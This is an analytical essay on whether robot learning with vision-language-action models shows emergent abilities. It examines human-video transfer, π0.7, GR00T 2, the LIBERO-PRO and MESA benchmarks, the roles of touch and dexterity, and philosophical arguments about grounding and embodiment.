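Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes this as roughly a twofold improvement. Scores did roughly double on the spice and dresser tasks, but those are the two tasks with all-or-nothing scoring. To succeed, the robot had to put all three spice bottles on the rack, or both a necklace and a hair clip in the right containers. If success on each object is independent, the rise from 32% to 71% on the spice task means a rise from 68% to 89% for each bottle, and the rise from 25% to 50% on the dresser task means a rise from 50% to 71% for each item. A gain of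 about 20 percentage points per object is less than a doubling of skill, but it is a very good result from a few hours of video.

In a later version of the paper, Kareer and colleagues sorted the failures into wrong attempts, where the robot tried the wrong thing or put an object in the wrong place, and fumbles, where it tried the right thing but did it badly. With the spices, human video cut wrong attempts from 39% to 6% but fumbles only from 29% to 23%. On the dresser, wrong attempts fell from 62% to 23% while fumbles rose from 12% to 26%, perhaps because the robot now got far enough to fumble. With the eggs, however, fumbles fell from 43% to 15% and wrong attempts hardly changed. The robots therefore mostly learned from people what to do and where, which Astra could also determine without a learned robot policy.

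Human video helped in much the same way as recordings from an unfamiliar robot. For the table-clearing task, the researchers also collected about seven and a half hours of recordings on a different robot arm. These recordings and the human video both improved the policy, but neither was as good as recordings from the test robot.

### A threshold or a steep curve?

The claim of emergence is based on an experiment in which the researchers varied the policy's earlier training, using six starting points. The first was a vision-language model with no robot training. The next four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, on the same types of robot as in the test. The last added recordings from many other robots. From each starting point, the researchers trained one policy with human video and one without, and measured the difference.

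Human video made no difference when the model had no robot training or only 25% of it. At 75% or more, human video helped substantially, and the other robots' recordings increased the benefit. On the dresser task, human video did not help at levels up to 50% and may have done some harm. Kareer and colleagues conclude that transfer appears once diversity passes "a critical threshold".

On the egg task, more robot training without human video stopped helping at some point. Physical Intelligence puts that point at about 60% of the data, an estimate between two tested levels. With human video, the score continued to rise. The extra robot recordings made the robot better at learning egg-sorting from people, although they didn't teach it the task themselves. Policies with little robot training gained nothing from the same human video. This is a reasonable candidate for a new ability, and harsh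 scoring can't explain it because the egg task is scored with partial credit.

Six starting points are too few to tell whether the ability arrived at a threshold. Each experiment consisted of 20 to 40 attempts. If that means 20 to 40 for each policy on each task, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a margin of error of 22 to 31 points, or 11 to 15 points for the average over four tasks. (The margins are probably narrower for tasks with partial credit.) If the true benefit grew in a straight line, from nothing at the lowest starting point to 25 points at the highest, it would be 5 points at the 25% level and 10 points at the 50% level. Both are within the margin of error, so steady growth could easily have looked like no benefit at the lower levels and then a benefit at the higher ones.

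The spacing of the levels also weakens the case for a threshold. Scaling laws describe what happens when data grow by some factor, and between the 25% and 100% levels they grow only fourfold. The case would be much stronger if tests at a dozen levels in that range, with hundreds of attempts at each, found no benefit at one level and nearly the full benefit at the next.

The network also stayed the same size throughout. Only the number and variety of recordings grew, so this isn't emergence in larger models as Wei's group meant it. Because both increased together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Ai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with π0.7. They trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on short unfamiliar tasks, although both had the same amount of data left.

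There is at least a plausible mechanism for a steep rise. When Kareer's group plotted the networks' internal representations, human and robot recordings formed separate clusters in the policies with little robot training and overlapped in those with a lot. Video of hands can change what a network does with a gripper only once its representations of the two overlap. The plots compress a great many dimensions into two, which can distort how separate the groups look, so they only hint at when the overlap began.

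### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

Ai and colleagues announced π0.7 as "a step-change in generalization". The design was mostly familiar, as described earlier, so the claim is about what the robot can do.

In the most striking result, π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e arms in 80% of attempts, although none of the folding recordings came from those arms. Most came from a small, light two-armed robot, and the UR5e arms are longer, heavier and harder to steer precisely. π0.7 also changed its technique. People steering the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 reached straight down with the larger arms, which suits their position better. It may have learned this from recordings of other tasks on those arms, in which case it combined a known task with a known way of moving.

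For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold a shirt by remote control of the UR5e. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. They had three attempts each, with no warm-up, and succeeded in 80.6% of them. (30 attempts can't give a rate of exactly 80.6%, so one of those figures must be slightly off.) With so few attempts, the operators' true rate could be roughly 63% to 90%. The robot therefore does about as well as experts on their first tries, but an expert would presumably improve with an afternoon's practice.

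Nobody trained a series of smaller π0.7 models to find the size at which shirt-folding on new arms begins. The best available substitute is a comparison with the company's earlier models, where the change looks fairly gradual. After training on several other kinds of robot, all three generations could set a table on a robot for which that task was new. When the recordings came only from the large UR5e pair and the test used the small robot, π0.5 did badly but π0.6 still did well. When a single large arm had to put shirts in a bag after training on two small ones, π0.7 was clearly ahead of both earlier models. Each generation handled a bigger change of body than the last. Progress was rapid, but π0.7's results are not inexplicable given those of π0.5 and π0.6.

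### The air fryer

In the other main demonstration, the robot has to open an air fryer, pick up a sweet potato, put it in and close the fryer. π0.7 fails when told only to cook the potato, but succeeds when a person talks it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

The coach supplies the plan and decides when each step is finished, but doesn't supply any movements. π0.7 must therefore already have been able to carry out each step with an appliance that was new or nearly new to it. Ai and colleagues then trained a second model on the coach's instructions to replace the coach. On five tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as it had with a human coach. The robot had lacked a list of steps, which the researchers could provide without recording any new movements.

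The dispute is about whether the steps were new. According to The Decoder, the company searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, an open collection of robot recordings. The company calls these quite different from its test. The Decoder looked at the DROID video and disagreed, because it shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and placing a bottle inside. Most of the test task is the same, with a sweet potato instead of a bottle. People have had the same suspicion about language models for years, since their training data sometimes contain the test questions.

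Ai and colleagues concede much of this. Their data are so large and varied that they can't say for certain which tasks are new, and the robot may be "remixing" skills from other situations. But they argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that for practical purposes it hardly matters whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of old skills.

Whether a robot recalls similar recordings or recombines what it has learned matters a great deal for predicting what it will do next, though they are right that a user who wants a cooked potato won't care. If there are 20 kitchen objects and 10 actions to do with each, there are 200 tasks. A robot that recalls needs a recording close to each of the 200, while a robot that recombines needs to learn only the 30 objects and actions. If its developers double these to 40 objects and 20 actions, the robot that recombines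 can do 800 tasks. Either kind of robot could succeed once with an air fryer, so that success doesn't show which kind π0.7 is.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that once a model begins to remix skills, "the capabilities are going up more than linearly with the amount of data". By the same arithmetic, we would expect this if the number of tasks grows with the number of combinations. It would make additional data much more valuable, but it doesn't require a threshold. A robot that recombines skills unreliably at first, and then a little more reliably each year, would show the same acceleration.

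### Keeping the combination out of the training data

A better test of recombination would withhold combinations chosen in advance and prevent the robot from succeeding by repeating a memorised movement. For a long time the standard simulated test, LIBERO, did neither. Policies now score above 98% on it, but its test scenes closely resemble its training scenes.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) keeps LIBERO's tasks but changes the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instructions or the surroundings. Policies that had scored above 90% on the original dropped to zero on some of these versions. Some had memorised a movement for each scene, so they still made the usual grasp after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and made the same movements when the instruction was gibberish.

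This seriously undermines high scores on LIBERO, but it is weaker evidence about what robot models can learn. If every training scene looks the same and calls for only one task, a policy can learn the task without using the instruction. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to follow-ups of LIBERO in general. It also says that all current robot models score near zero on them, which is too strong if it includes LIBERO-PRO, since ScaleVLA's versions scored between 23% and 45% there.

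MESA is their alternative, also in simulation. Each scene contains several objects and destinations that would make sense as a task, so the robot has to use the instruction to find out which one is meant. The single-arm training set has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks. One part of the test then asks for familiar steps in combinations that the training set leaves out, and another for kinds of object that it never includes. These are the success rates with one arm:

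| Policy | Familiar tasks | New combinations of steps | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, no pretraining | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 25.0% | 15.0% | 14.1% |
| Same design as π0, no robot pretraining | 30.7% | 17.7% | 7.7% |
| π0 | 43.1% | 27.5% | 11.6% |
| π0-FAST (π0 with movements as tokens) | 46.5% | 28.9% | 8.4% |
| π0.5 | 62.8% | 46.7% | 26.4% |

Policies that succeed more often on familiar tasks also succeed more often on new combinations of them. No policy does well on the familiar tasks but fails completely at recombining them. We would expect some to do so if the ability to recombine appeared suddenly at a threshold in this range. The policies differ in design as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but gradual improvement would produce this pattern.

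Recombination itself may also reduce performance less than it appears to, because some of the new combinations are longer than the familiar tasks, such as two pick-and-place jobs in a row. A robot that succeeds at each job 62.8% of the time would complete both only 39% of the time. If half the new tasks were twice as long, the extra length alone would lower π0.5's average to about 51%, not far above the 46.7% it scored.

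Robot pretraining didn't always help. With one arm, it raised π0's success on new combinations from 17.7% to 27.5%. With two arms, success barely changed, from 17.9% to 18.4%, even though the pretraining data included a similar two-armed robot. This makes it hard to say in general how much robot pretraining is enough to produce a new ability.

New kinds of object are a more serious weakness. Wilcox and colleagues recorded whether a robot that failed had completed one of the other possible tasks in the scene. From the success rate $S$ and the rate of completing a wrong task $D$, they calculate how often a completed task was the right one:

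$$L = \frac{S}{S+D}$$

For π0.5 with one arm, $L$ is 81.5% on new combinations but only 44.1% on new kinds of object. Since it succeeded in 26.4% of attempts with new kinds of object, it must have completed a wrong task in about 33% of them. It could move objects well enough, but it moved the wrong one more often than the right one.

A general-purpose language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had no such difficulty when Wilcox's group let it control the two-armed robot through commands, without any training on the tasks. It succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at the tasks that were familiar to the other policies. With the new kinds of object, it succeeded in 52.4%, compared with 18.6% for π0.5. It was poor at passing objects between the arms and at operating things with moving parts. Some models therefore contain knowledge of what objects are called, but π0.5 either lacks it or doesn't use it after training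 on a few thousand demonstrations.

Wilcox's group tested π0.5, not π0.7, and Ai and colleagues say that earlier robot models could not recombine skills well. They report success rates above 90% for many tasks in π0.7's training data, compared with 60% to 80% for unfamiliar ones. That would be a smaller relative drop than the drop for most policies on MESA's new combinations, but the company chose the tasks and says it can't be sure which of them were new.

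## Do touch and dexterity need more than current methods provide?

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old (quoted in the blog post *Moravecs Paradox*). This is now called Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the newer example of language models that can solve mathematical olympiad problems at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

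Handling objects is hard for machines, and Physical Intelligence blames a shortage of data. Nobody knows consciously how they hold a knife, so engineers can't program the skill and the web contains few useful descriptions of it. The more usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors handled objects every day and hardly ever calculated an integral, so handling objects feels effortless and we underestimate it. This explains why the difficulty surprises people, but not what causes it.

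Part of Moravec's list has become much easier since 1988. Computers now recognise objects well because they learn from huge numbers of images, and robots learn in simulation to climb stairs and do backflips. Using hands remains the hardest part. The paradox is right about the difficulty, but we can't tell from it whether the solution needs a new method or only the right data.

### Lighting a match with numb fingertips

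The best-known case for pessimism about robot hands is Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids.

Brooks starts with the successes that humanoid companies hope to repeat. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all improved enormously through end-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole path from input to output without hand-written stages in between. But in each case, he argues, engineers first put the input into a suitable form:

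- Speech systems usually cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Much of this processing goes back to telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs.
- Image systems arrange the camera's stream of numbers into a grid. A convolutional network then looks for the same patterns everywhere in the grid, so it recognises a cat in the corner as easily as one in the middle. Its design imitates cells that biologists found in the brains of cats and monkeys.
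- Language models receive text as tokens, and writing was already a way to store language and send it to someone else.

People have spent a long time learning to record sounds, images and words so that somebody far away can understand them, but there is no standard way to record what a fingertip feels and play it back to another person.

Human hands rely heavily on touch. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger.

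The training data for humanoids contain almost no information about touch. Two American companies, Figure and Tesla, have said they will teach their humanoids from video of people at work. Teleoperation is only slightly better. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, a roboticist, who says that operators get no force feedback at the wrist, have little control over individual fingers and feel nothing through the robot's hands. Holson guesses that the resulting precision is about 1 to 3 cm, which is enough for folding towels but not for picking a match out of a box.

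Brooks concludes that more of the same recordings won't produce human dexterity, because they leave out the information that dexterity depends on.

The historical argument is the weaker part of his case. Many newer image models are transformers, which have less built-in structure than convolutional networks and learn more of it from data. A well-designed input may therefore reduce the data needed without being essential. The match experiment is also less decisive than it looks, because the woman did light the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, and she had learned the task with normal fingertips and had no time to adapt to the loss. The experiment shows that a person who relies on touch does much worse after suddenly losing it, but it doesn't rule out that a machine which never had touch could learn the task another way.

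Brooks gives a better example in reply to a reader. He can reach into the inner pocket of a bag, tell the objects apart without seeing them, and pull out the one he wants. A robot with only cameras can't learn to do that from any amount of video, because the cameras receive no information about what is in the pocket.

### A missing sense or a missing method?

Most of Brooks's argument concerns sensors and data, although his title sounds like a verdict on learning. When another reader suggested other kinds of sensor, he replied that he wasn't arguing against those but against "the all vision approach using conventional RGB cameras" (ordinary colour cameras).

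He also describes an experiment from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that he considers a step in the right direction. A person wears a glove with a robot hand rigidly attached about 10 cm from their own. The robot's fingers copy the person's, the person feels some of the forces at the joints, and touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact. A learning algorithm can then train on both the movements and the touch data. Someone who holds the continuity view could endorse this whole programme.

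Only one part of Brooks's essay questions the method itself. He objects that a policy reacts only to current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. He thinks a dexterous robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. His suspicion is reasonable, but he presents no experiment in which a policy with good touch data fails because it lacks a plan. Some current systems also have more structure than he describes. For example, π0.7 receives a short history of images and an instruction for the next step.

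### Where the 100,000 years come from

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, makes a different argument about data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), where he asks how long robots will take to get as much training data as vision-language models have.

The first step is to convert the words and images in a vision-language model's training data into the time a person would need to read or view them. Goldberg puts this at around 100,000 years, a figure he takes from a 2024 social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. A rough check gives the same order of magnitude. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is about as much text as developers use to train a large language model.

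The second step looks at robots. Goldberg says that robot data must combine video with the robot's motion commands, and that the largest such collection reported at the time contained about one year of recordings. A large team with many robots had collected it in under a year. At that rate,

$$\frac{100{,}000 \text{ years of data}}{1 \text{ year of data per year}} = 100{,}000 \text{ years.}$$

The number measures both an amount of data and a waiting time. The two are equal only because data accumulated at about one year's worth per year.

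The waiting time assumes that this rate never rises. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount each year after that, the total after $n$ years would be $2^n - 1$, which reaches 100,000 in about 17 years. With growth of 50% a year, it would take about 27. The 100,000-year figure is easy to mistake for a forecast, but Goldberg clearly doesn't mean it as one, since his article is about how to collect data faster.

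How much data a robot needs is also uncertain. The comparison equates an hour of reading with an hour of robot movement and assumes that a robot needs as many hours as a chatbot. A child can butter bread and use a key after eight years of experience, although evolution gave the child a head start. Robots have a head start too, because a VLA inherits its knowledge of objects and language from its backbone. But demanding movements may need more data than the comparison allows for, as Xu and colleagues found when they tightened the fit between peg and hole.

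Goldberg doubts that either simulation or online video will provide a shortcut. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic details of the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, but reconstructing exact finger movements in three dimensions from flat images is very hard. He doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

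Both doubts look somewhat too strong a year later. In *Practice Makes Precise*, an NVIDIA announcement, Docca (2026) says simulation now helps researchers teach robots to align gears and connect cables. Human video also helped the robots in Kareer's study, although it came from cameras on the head and wrists, and such footage is easier to learn from than YouTube videos.

### Engineering first, learning later

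Goldberg proposes putting robots into commercial work before they are general-purpose, so that the work produces data. A robot that does only one job must be reliable from the start, so he would combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, with separate modules for calculating joint angles, planning paths and filtering sensor signals. Engineers can test and repair each module, and often guarantee its performance. The data the robots collect then improve the learned parts and help the robots take on related tasks.

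Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, works this way. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data in four years. A machine drops a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Goldberg says he has heard that the success of Waymo's robot taxis depends on a similar combination.

This is good evidence that the approach can pay for its own data collection, but 22 years' worth of data in four years is only 5.5 years' worth per year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years' worth would take about 18,000 years. Most of Ambi's data also come from similar jobs, but Goldberg himself says that general-purpose robots need variety in tasks, objects and places. The plan therefore depends on companies finding many different jobs for such robots and expanding their fleets quickly.

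Goldberg accepts computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more data and computation eventually beat methods built on human insight, and he expects learned models to surpass his engineering in time. According to The Robot Report's summary, he claims that robots won't acquire skills as quickly as chatbots acquired language. This disagreement is about speed, so it is compatible with the view that robot learning continues existing methods.

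### Learning hand movements from video

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, is the largest test so far of the approach that Brooks attacks. Like DreamZero, it is a world action model. The Russian technology press article *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained it on 402,730 hours of first-person video of people at work, 10,184 hours of recordings with a hand-held gripper and 23,500 hours of teleoperation.

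These recordings total about 50 years, but Goldberg's definition excludes video without motion commands, and the teleoperation data totals only 2.7 years. The gap is closing quickly if human video is a good substitute for robot data, but has hardly changed otherwise.

There is some evidence that it is a partial substitute. On 72 tasks for Dexter, a robot with two jointed hands, NVIDIA compared models trained with different shares of the human video. Using all of the video instead of none raised success on the real robot from 50% to 70%. The robot also succeeded at four laboratory procedures that were in its training data only as recordings from people's head and wrist cameras. For an earlier model, GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA says that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video more than doubled average task completion, including with hands that have 22 independent movements. The company calls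 this the first scaling law for robot dexterity, although twenty times the data is a large increase for that gain.

The most widely reported result comes from another test, with 50 tasks. GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts without a demonstration on the robot, 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and the further training took about half an hour on a single graphics card.

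These numbers are less impressive because of how NVIDIA selected the tasks. According to Infobae, which cites TechRepublic, the 50 tasks came from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. For example, if a robot averaged 95% on 50 tasks and 45% on 30 others after five demonstrations, its average over all 80 would be about 76%, but engineers who kept only the best 50 could report 95%.

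This rule excluded from the 50 any task on which the robot never got past 30%, so a high final score was almost guaranteed. If the engineers used the same attempts to select and score the tasks, luck inflates the score further, because tasks on which the robot happened to do well were more likely to be selected. The 40% is probably too high as well, since tasks that a model learns quickly tend to resemble what it was already trained on.

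The 71% result after one demonstration is more informative because the selection rule doesn't determine it. More than half of the total improvement came from that single demonstration. So when GR00T 2 can learn a task, it often learns it very quickly, but the test doesn't measure how often it can learn one. NVIDIA plans to release the model in December 2026, which would let other groups test it on tasks they choose.

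Infobae reports that robots running GR00T 2, which has no direct touch input, lit matches. This is evidence against reading Brooks's example to mean that lighting a match requires sensitive fingertips, but one skill is far from general human dexterity.

In another series of tests, a reasoning model split a job into steps and checked progress while GR00T 2 made the movements. Together they plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 attempts. They assembled three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. This partly answers Brooks's point about plans, because a general-purpose model can evidently supply a plan. But it can't make the rapid adjustments he also had in mind. In a rubbish-sorting test, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between the reasoning model's decisions.

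The failures give Brooks more support. Infobae, citing The Decoder, reports that GR00T 2 sometimes misses subtle mistakes, such as a half-turned screw. Such a screw may look much like a tight one, but a person holding the screwdriver can feel the difference.

### The Robot Olympics

GR00T 2's developers selected their own tasks, whereas Physical Intelligence let a sceptic, Holson, choose them. In September 2025, Holson published a "Humanoid Olympic Games" of household tasks, with five events that each had a bronze, silver and gold level. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away. Brooks's essay cites the list as things that any eight-year-old can do and humanoids can't.

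Three months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done the gold task in three events and the silver task in the other two. The robots went through a self-closing door, used a key, washed a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and picked up mock dog droppings with a bag. The engineers trained a separate model based on π0.6 for each task, usually with less than nine hours of new recordings.

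Physical Intelligence counts a task as solved if the robot can do it, even if unreliably, and the average success rate was 52%. The engineers also changed some conditions, such as using a stationary robot. Even so, the result is real evidence against the idea that such tasks require touch sensors, since π0.6 controls its robots from camera images and joint positions.

The bag task shows how a robot can get around a missing ability. In IEEE Spectrum's version of the list, Holson says he opens a bag by sliding its layers between his fingertips, a motion he isn't sure most robot hands can make. Physical Intelligence's robot has simple grippers, but it learned to separate the edge of the bag and pull it over one gripper.

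The robot's hardware made the two remaining gold tasks impossible. Its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules forbid. These failures therefore don't show what the learning algorithm could have done with a better hand.

The engineers also trained an ordinary vision-language model, which had no earlier robot training, on the new recordings. It completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress, compared with 72% for the model based on π0.6. Robot data from other tasks therefore made a large difference, which fits Physical Intelligence's view that Moravec's paradox is mostly about missing data.

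Brooks could reply that each policy learned one task. He complained that earlier robot hands did one thing well in a video and couldn't do much else, and training separately for each task doesn't refute that.

A robot without touch sensors can still get some information about force from its joints. In the simple controller described earlier, a joint's effort depends on the distance between its target and its measured position. Suppose a gripper tries to close 10 mm further than a cup allows, and its controller adds half a newton of force for each millimetre. The fingers stop 10 mm short of the target and press with 5 newtons. A policy that has both the target and the measured position could learn to use the difference as a crude measure of force. Brooks doubts that sensing in the motors will be enough and thinks some sensing has to be in the robot's skin. A motor can register how hard the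 gripper is squeezing, but it gives little information about where the object touches the finger or whether the object has begun to slip.

### Forces written as numbers

To isolate what touch contributes, the same system has to attempt the same tasks with and without it. Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra on five simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle on a shelf and inserting an HDMI plug. They ran 100 trials for each kind of input, 20 per task.

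| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images only | 14% |
| Touch readings only | 16% |
| Camera images and touch images | 30% |
| Camera images and forces as text | 50% |
| Camera images, touch images and forces as text | 48% |

The touch images show the raw sensor readings, and the text gives the measured force along three axes. With 100 trials each, the increases from 14% to 30% and from 30% to 50% are probably real, but the difference between 50% and 48% could easily be chance.

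Astra used the force readings sensibly. When the force rose sharply as Astra pushed the bottle onto the shelf, it backed off, corrected the position and tried again. With the plug, it treated a rise in the vertical forces as a sign of an obstruction.

For these tasks, touch works like one more input. Astra's parameters stayed the same across conditions, and it needed no new learning algorithm. A general-purpose model that had probably seen few touch readings of this kind could still use them when they were given in a familiar form. Three force components also carry far less information than the signals from 17,000 receptors, so a robot may benefit from touch without having anything close to the human sense.

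But the experiment also supports Brooks on a point for which his other evidence was thin. Replacing raw touch images with a few numbers raised success by 20 points, a larger gain than adding the touch images had produced. Someone had to decide to keep only the force along three axes, much as the telephone engineers had to decide which parts of a voice to keep. A model trained on large amounts of touch data might learn to interpret the raw images itself, but Astra did much worse with them than with the numbers.

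Astra scored 72.5% on the full set of eight touch tasks, compared with a published 62.9% for FTP-1, a specialised policy. Astra had an advantage in this comparison because it also received exact depth maps and a demonstration.

The simulation makes touch look easier than it is. It calculates each force directly, without the wear and drift of a real sensor. The simulator also pauses while Astra reasons, but people tighten their grip on a slipping object in roughly a tenth of a second. Astra and π0.7 both react too slowly for that, so adding touch to their inputs would not be enough. Engineers would probably need a small, fast program between the sensor and the motors, either hand-written or learned. This would change the robot's design, but feedback loops of this kind are among the oldest tools in robotics.

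The view that dexterity needs a new method would gain support if a policy trained on plenty of good touch data stopped improving well short of human skill. Nobody has yet published a collection of touch recordings close to the size of GR00T 2's video data, so neither side can cite such a test.

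## Must a machine act in the world to understand it?

Brooks's complaint about robot hands is that current recordings leave out touch, though in principle somebody could record it. An older and much broader objection is that a machine can't understand the world from recordings, however complete, because understanding comes from acting. If so, a robot that learns by doing would be a different kind of thing from a chatbot, even if both used the same algorithm.

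People who say a machine must act in the world to understand it may mean that the machine needs a body to understand anything, that a body merely helps, or that the machine has to act and observe the results. The last of these doesn't require a body, since a program can run code and read the error message. The arguments for needing a body are mostly philosophical, while those for needing feedback are mostly technical.

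### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when most researchers wrote programs that stored facts and applied rules to them. He argued that everyday skill works differently. Someone carrying a full cup of tea through a crowded room adjusts their grip and pace without consulting any rules. A machine that used rules for this would also need rules for deciding which of them matter at the moment, then rules for applying those, and so on.

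*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, contrasts this symbolic approach with attempts to model the brain. Much of the objection to rules does not apply to neural networks, because nobody writes the rules. Robotics has since largely moved toward Hubert Dreyfus's view, but through ordinary machine learning.

The brothers also worried that a neural network might generalise from its examples in ways that no human would. They thought it might need humanlike desires and a humanlike body to share our sense of which things are similar. Dreyfus returned to this idea in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). The German philosopher Martin Heidegger held that we first understand things by using them, as we understand a hammer by hammering. Dreyfus thought that even researchers who had adopted this view had not gone far enough, and that a machine would need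 something close to a human body and human concerns before things could matter to it as they do to us.

Part of this is a testable prediction. In the MESA tests, a general-purpose language model handled new kinds of object much better than π0.5 did, despite π0.5's robot training. The language model presumably learned what counts as a bowl from text and images, so a body doesn't seem necessary for learning which things people group together. The result provides little evidence about manual skill, where Dreyfus's argument is strongest.

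### The dictionary merry-go-round

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters with other unfamiliar strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages from texts alone, but Harnad says they could do this only because they already had a first language and experience of the world, both of which a program that only manipulates symbols lacks.

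Harnad built on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which a man who knows no Chinese follows instructions to answer Chinese messages perfectly but understands none of his answers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's objection also applies to neural networks, while Harnad criticized only symbolic AI and thought the problem could be solved.

Harnad's solution looks a lot like the first stage of training a VLA. A learner receives sensory impressions of horses and learns which features distinguish them from mules and donkeys. The learner then attaches the word "horse" to those features. Once a few words have meaning in this way, they can be used to explain others, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is. He suggested neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the features.

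A vision-language model learns to connect names with visual features from images and captions, which is roughly what he proposed. His paper therefore only weakly supports the claim that a machine needs a body. He says that the link between a name and an object results from a history of interacting with such objects, but the mechanism he describes depends more clearly on seeing objects than on handling them.

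*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he had a separate doubt about neural networks. He thought that a network on its own could link names to objects but couldn't combine the names systematically. That doubt is much less convincing now that language models write so well and robot policies complete at least some new combinations of familiar steps.

Some models have only ever received text, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) holds is ungrounded, like the symbols in Harnad's dictionary. The usual reply is that a huge body of text is much richer than a dictionary. It contains many descriptions of what happened when people lifted, dropped and spilled things, and a network can recover a lot of the world's structure from them.

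This reply is mostly right, but structure alone leaves out part of what words mean. Suppose somebody swapped the words "left" and "right" in everything ever written. A model trained only on the swapped text would give the swapped answers, and nothing in its training would reveal the mistake. A few correctly captioned photographs would fix it, so a camera can supply the meaning that text lacks without the model moving anything.

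Some roboticists reject the problem of how to attach symbols to the world. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, calls it ill-posed because it starts with symbols that a designer has fixed in advance.

### A robot that stole soda cans

Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis" in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, 35 years before his essay on humanoid hands. Under this hypothesis, an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output don't count. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that looks often enough doesn't need a detailed internal description, which may be out of date.

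One of his robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. One part of its program lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the part that controlled the arm. That part started moving the arm when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. Herbert would therefore also take a can that somebody held out to it.

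Brooks's argument from evolution resembles Moravec's paradox. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so he concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and sense. He rejected the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and engineers could start with them, because the mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his.

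That comparison has since reversed. The most versatile robots now use a backbone trained on text and images from the internet, which is the wrong source of knowledge under the 1990 hypothesis. Brooks called his hypothesis empirical, so it can be judged by evidence, and the evidence has gone against it as a claim about what a useful robot needs. His view of what is difficult has held up much better, as Astra's failure to make a humanoid walk suggests.

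Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that Brooks's real innovation was removing central control, since his robots had about as much internal representation as traditional AI. If Müller is right, VLAs are even further from Brooks's design than they look, because one large network handles the images, the instruction and the movement.

The claim that a body helps with understanding is easier to defend than the claim that it is necessary. Robohub's *why intelligence requires both body and brain* describes research on experienced Tetris players, who work out where to put a piece faster by rotating it on the screen as they think. But a program without a body could also rotate the pieces, so this is better evidence that acting helps than that having a body does.

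### What a robot could settle

Robot results can't settle whether words mean anything to the machine. Searle assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so neither a robot's success at a task such as washing dishes nor its failure would show whether Searle is right. If understanding means being able to do things, however, robot results are the right evidence.

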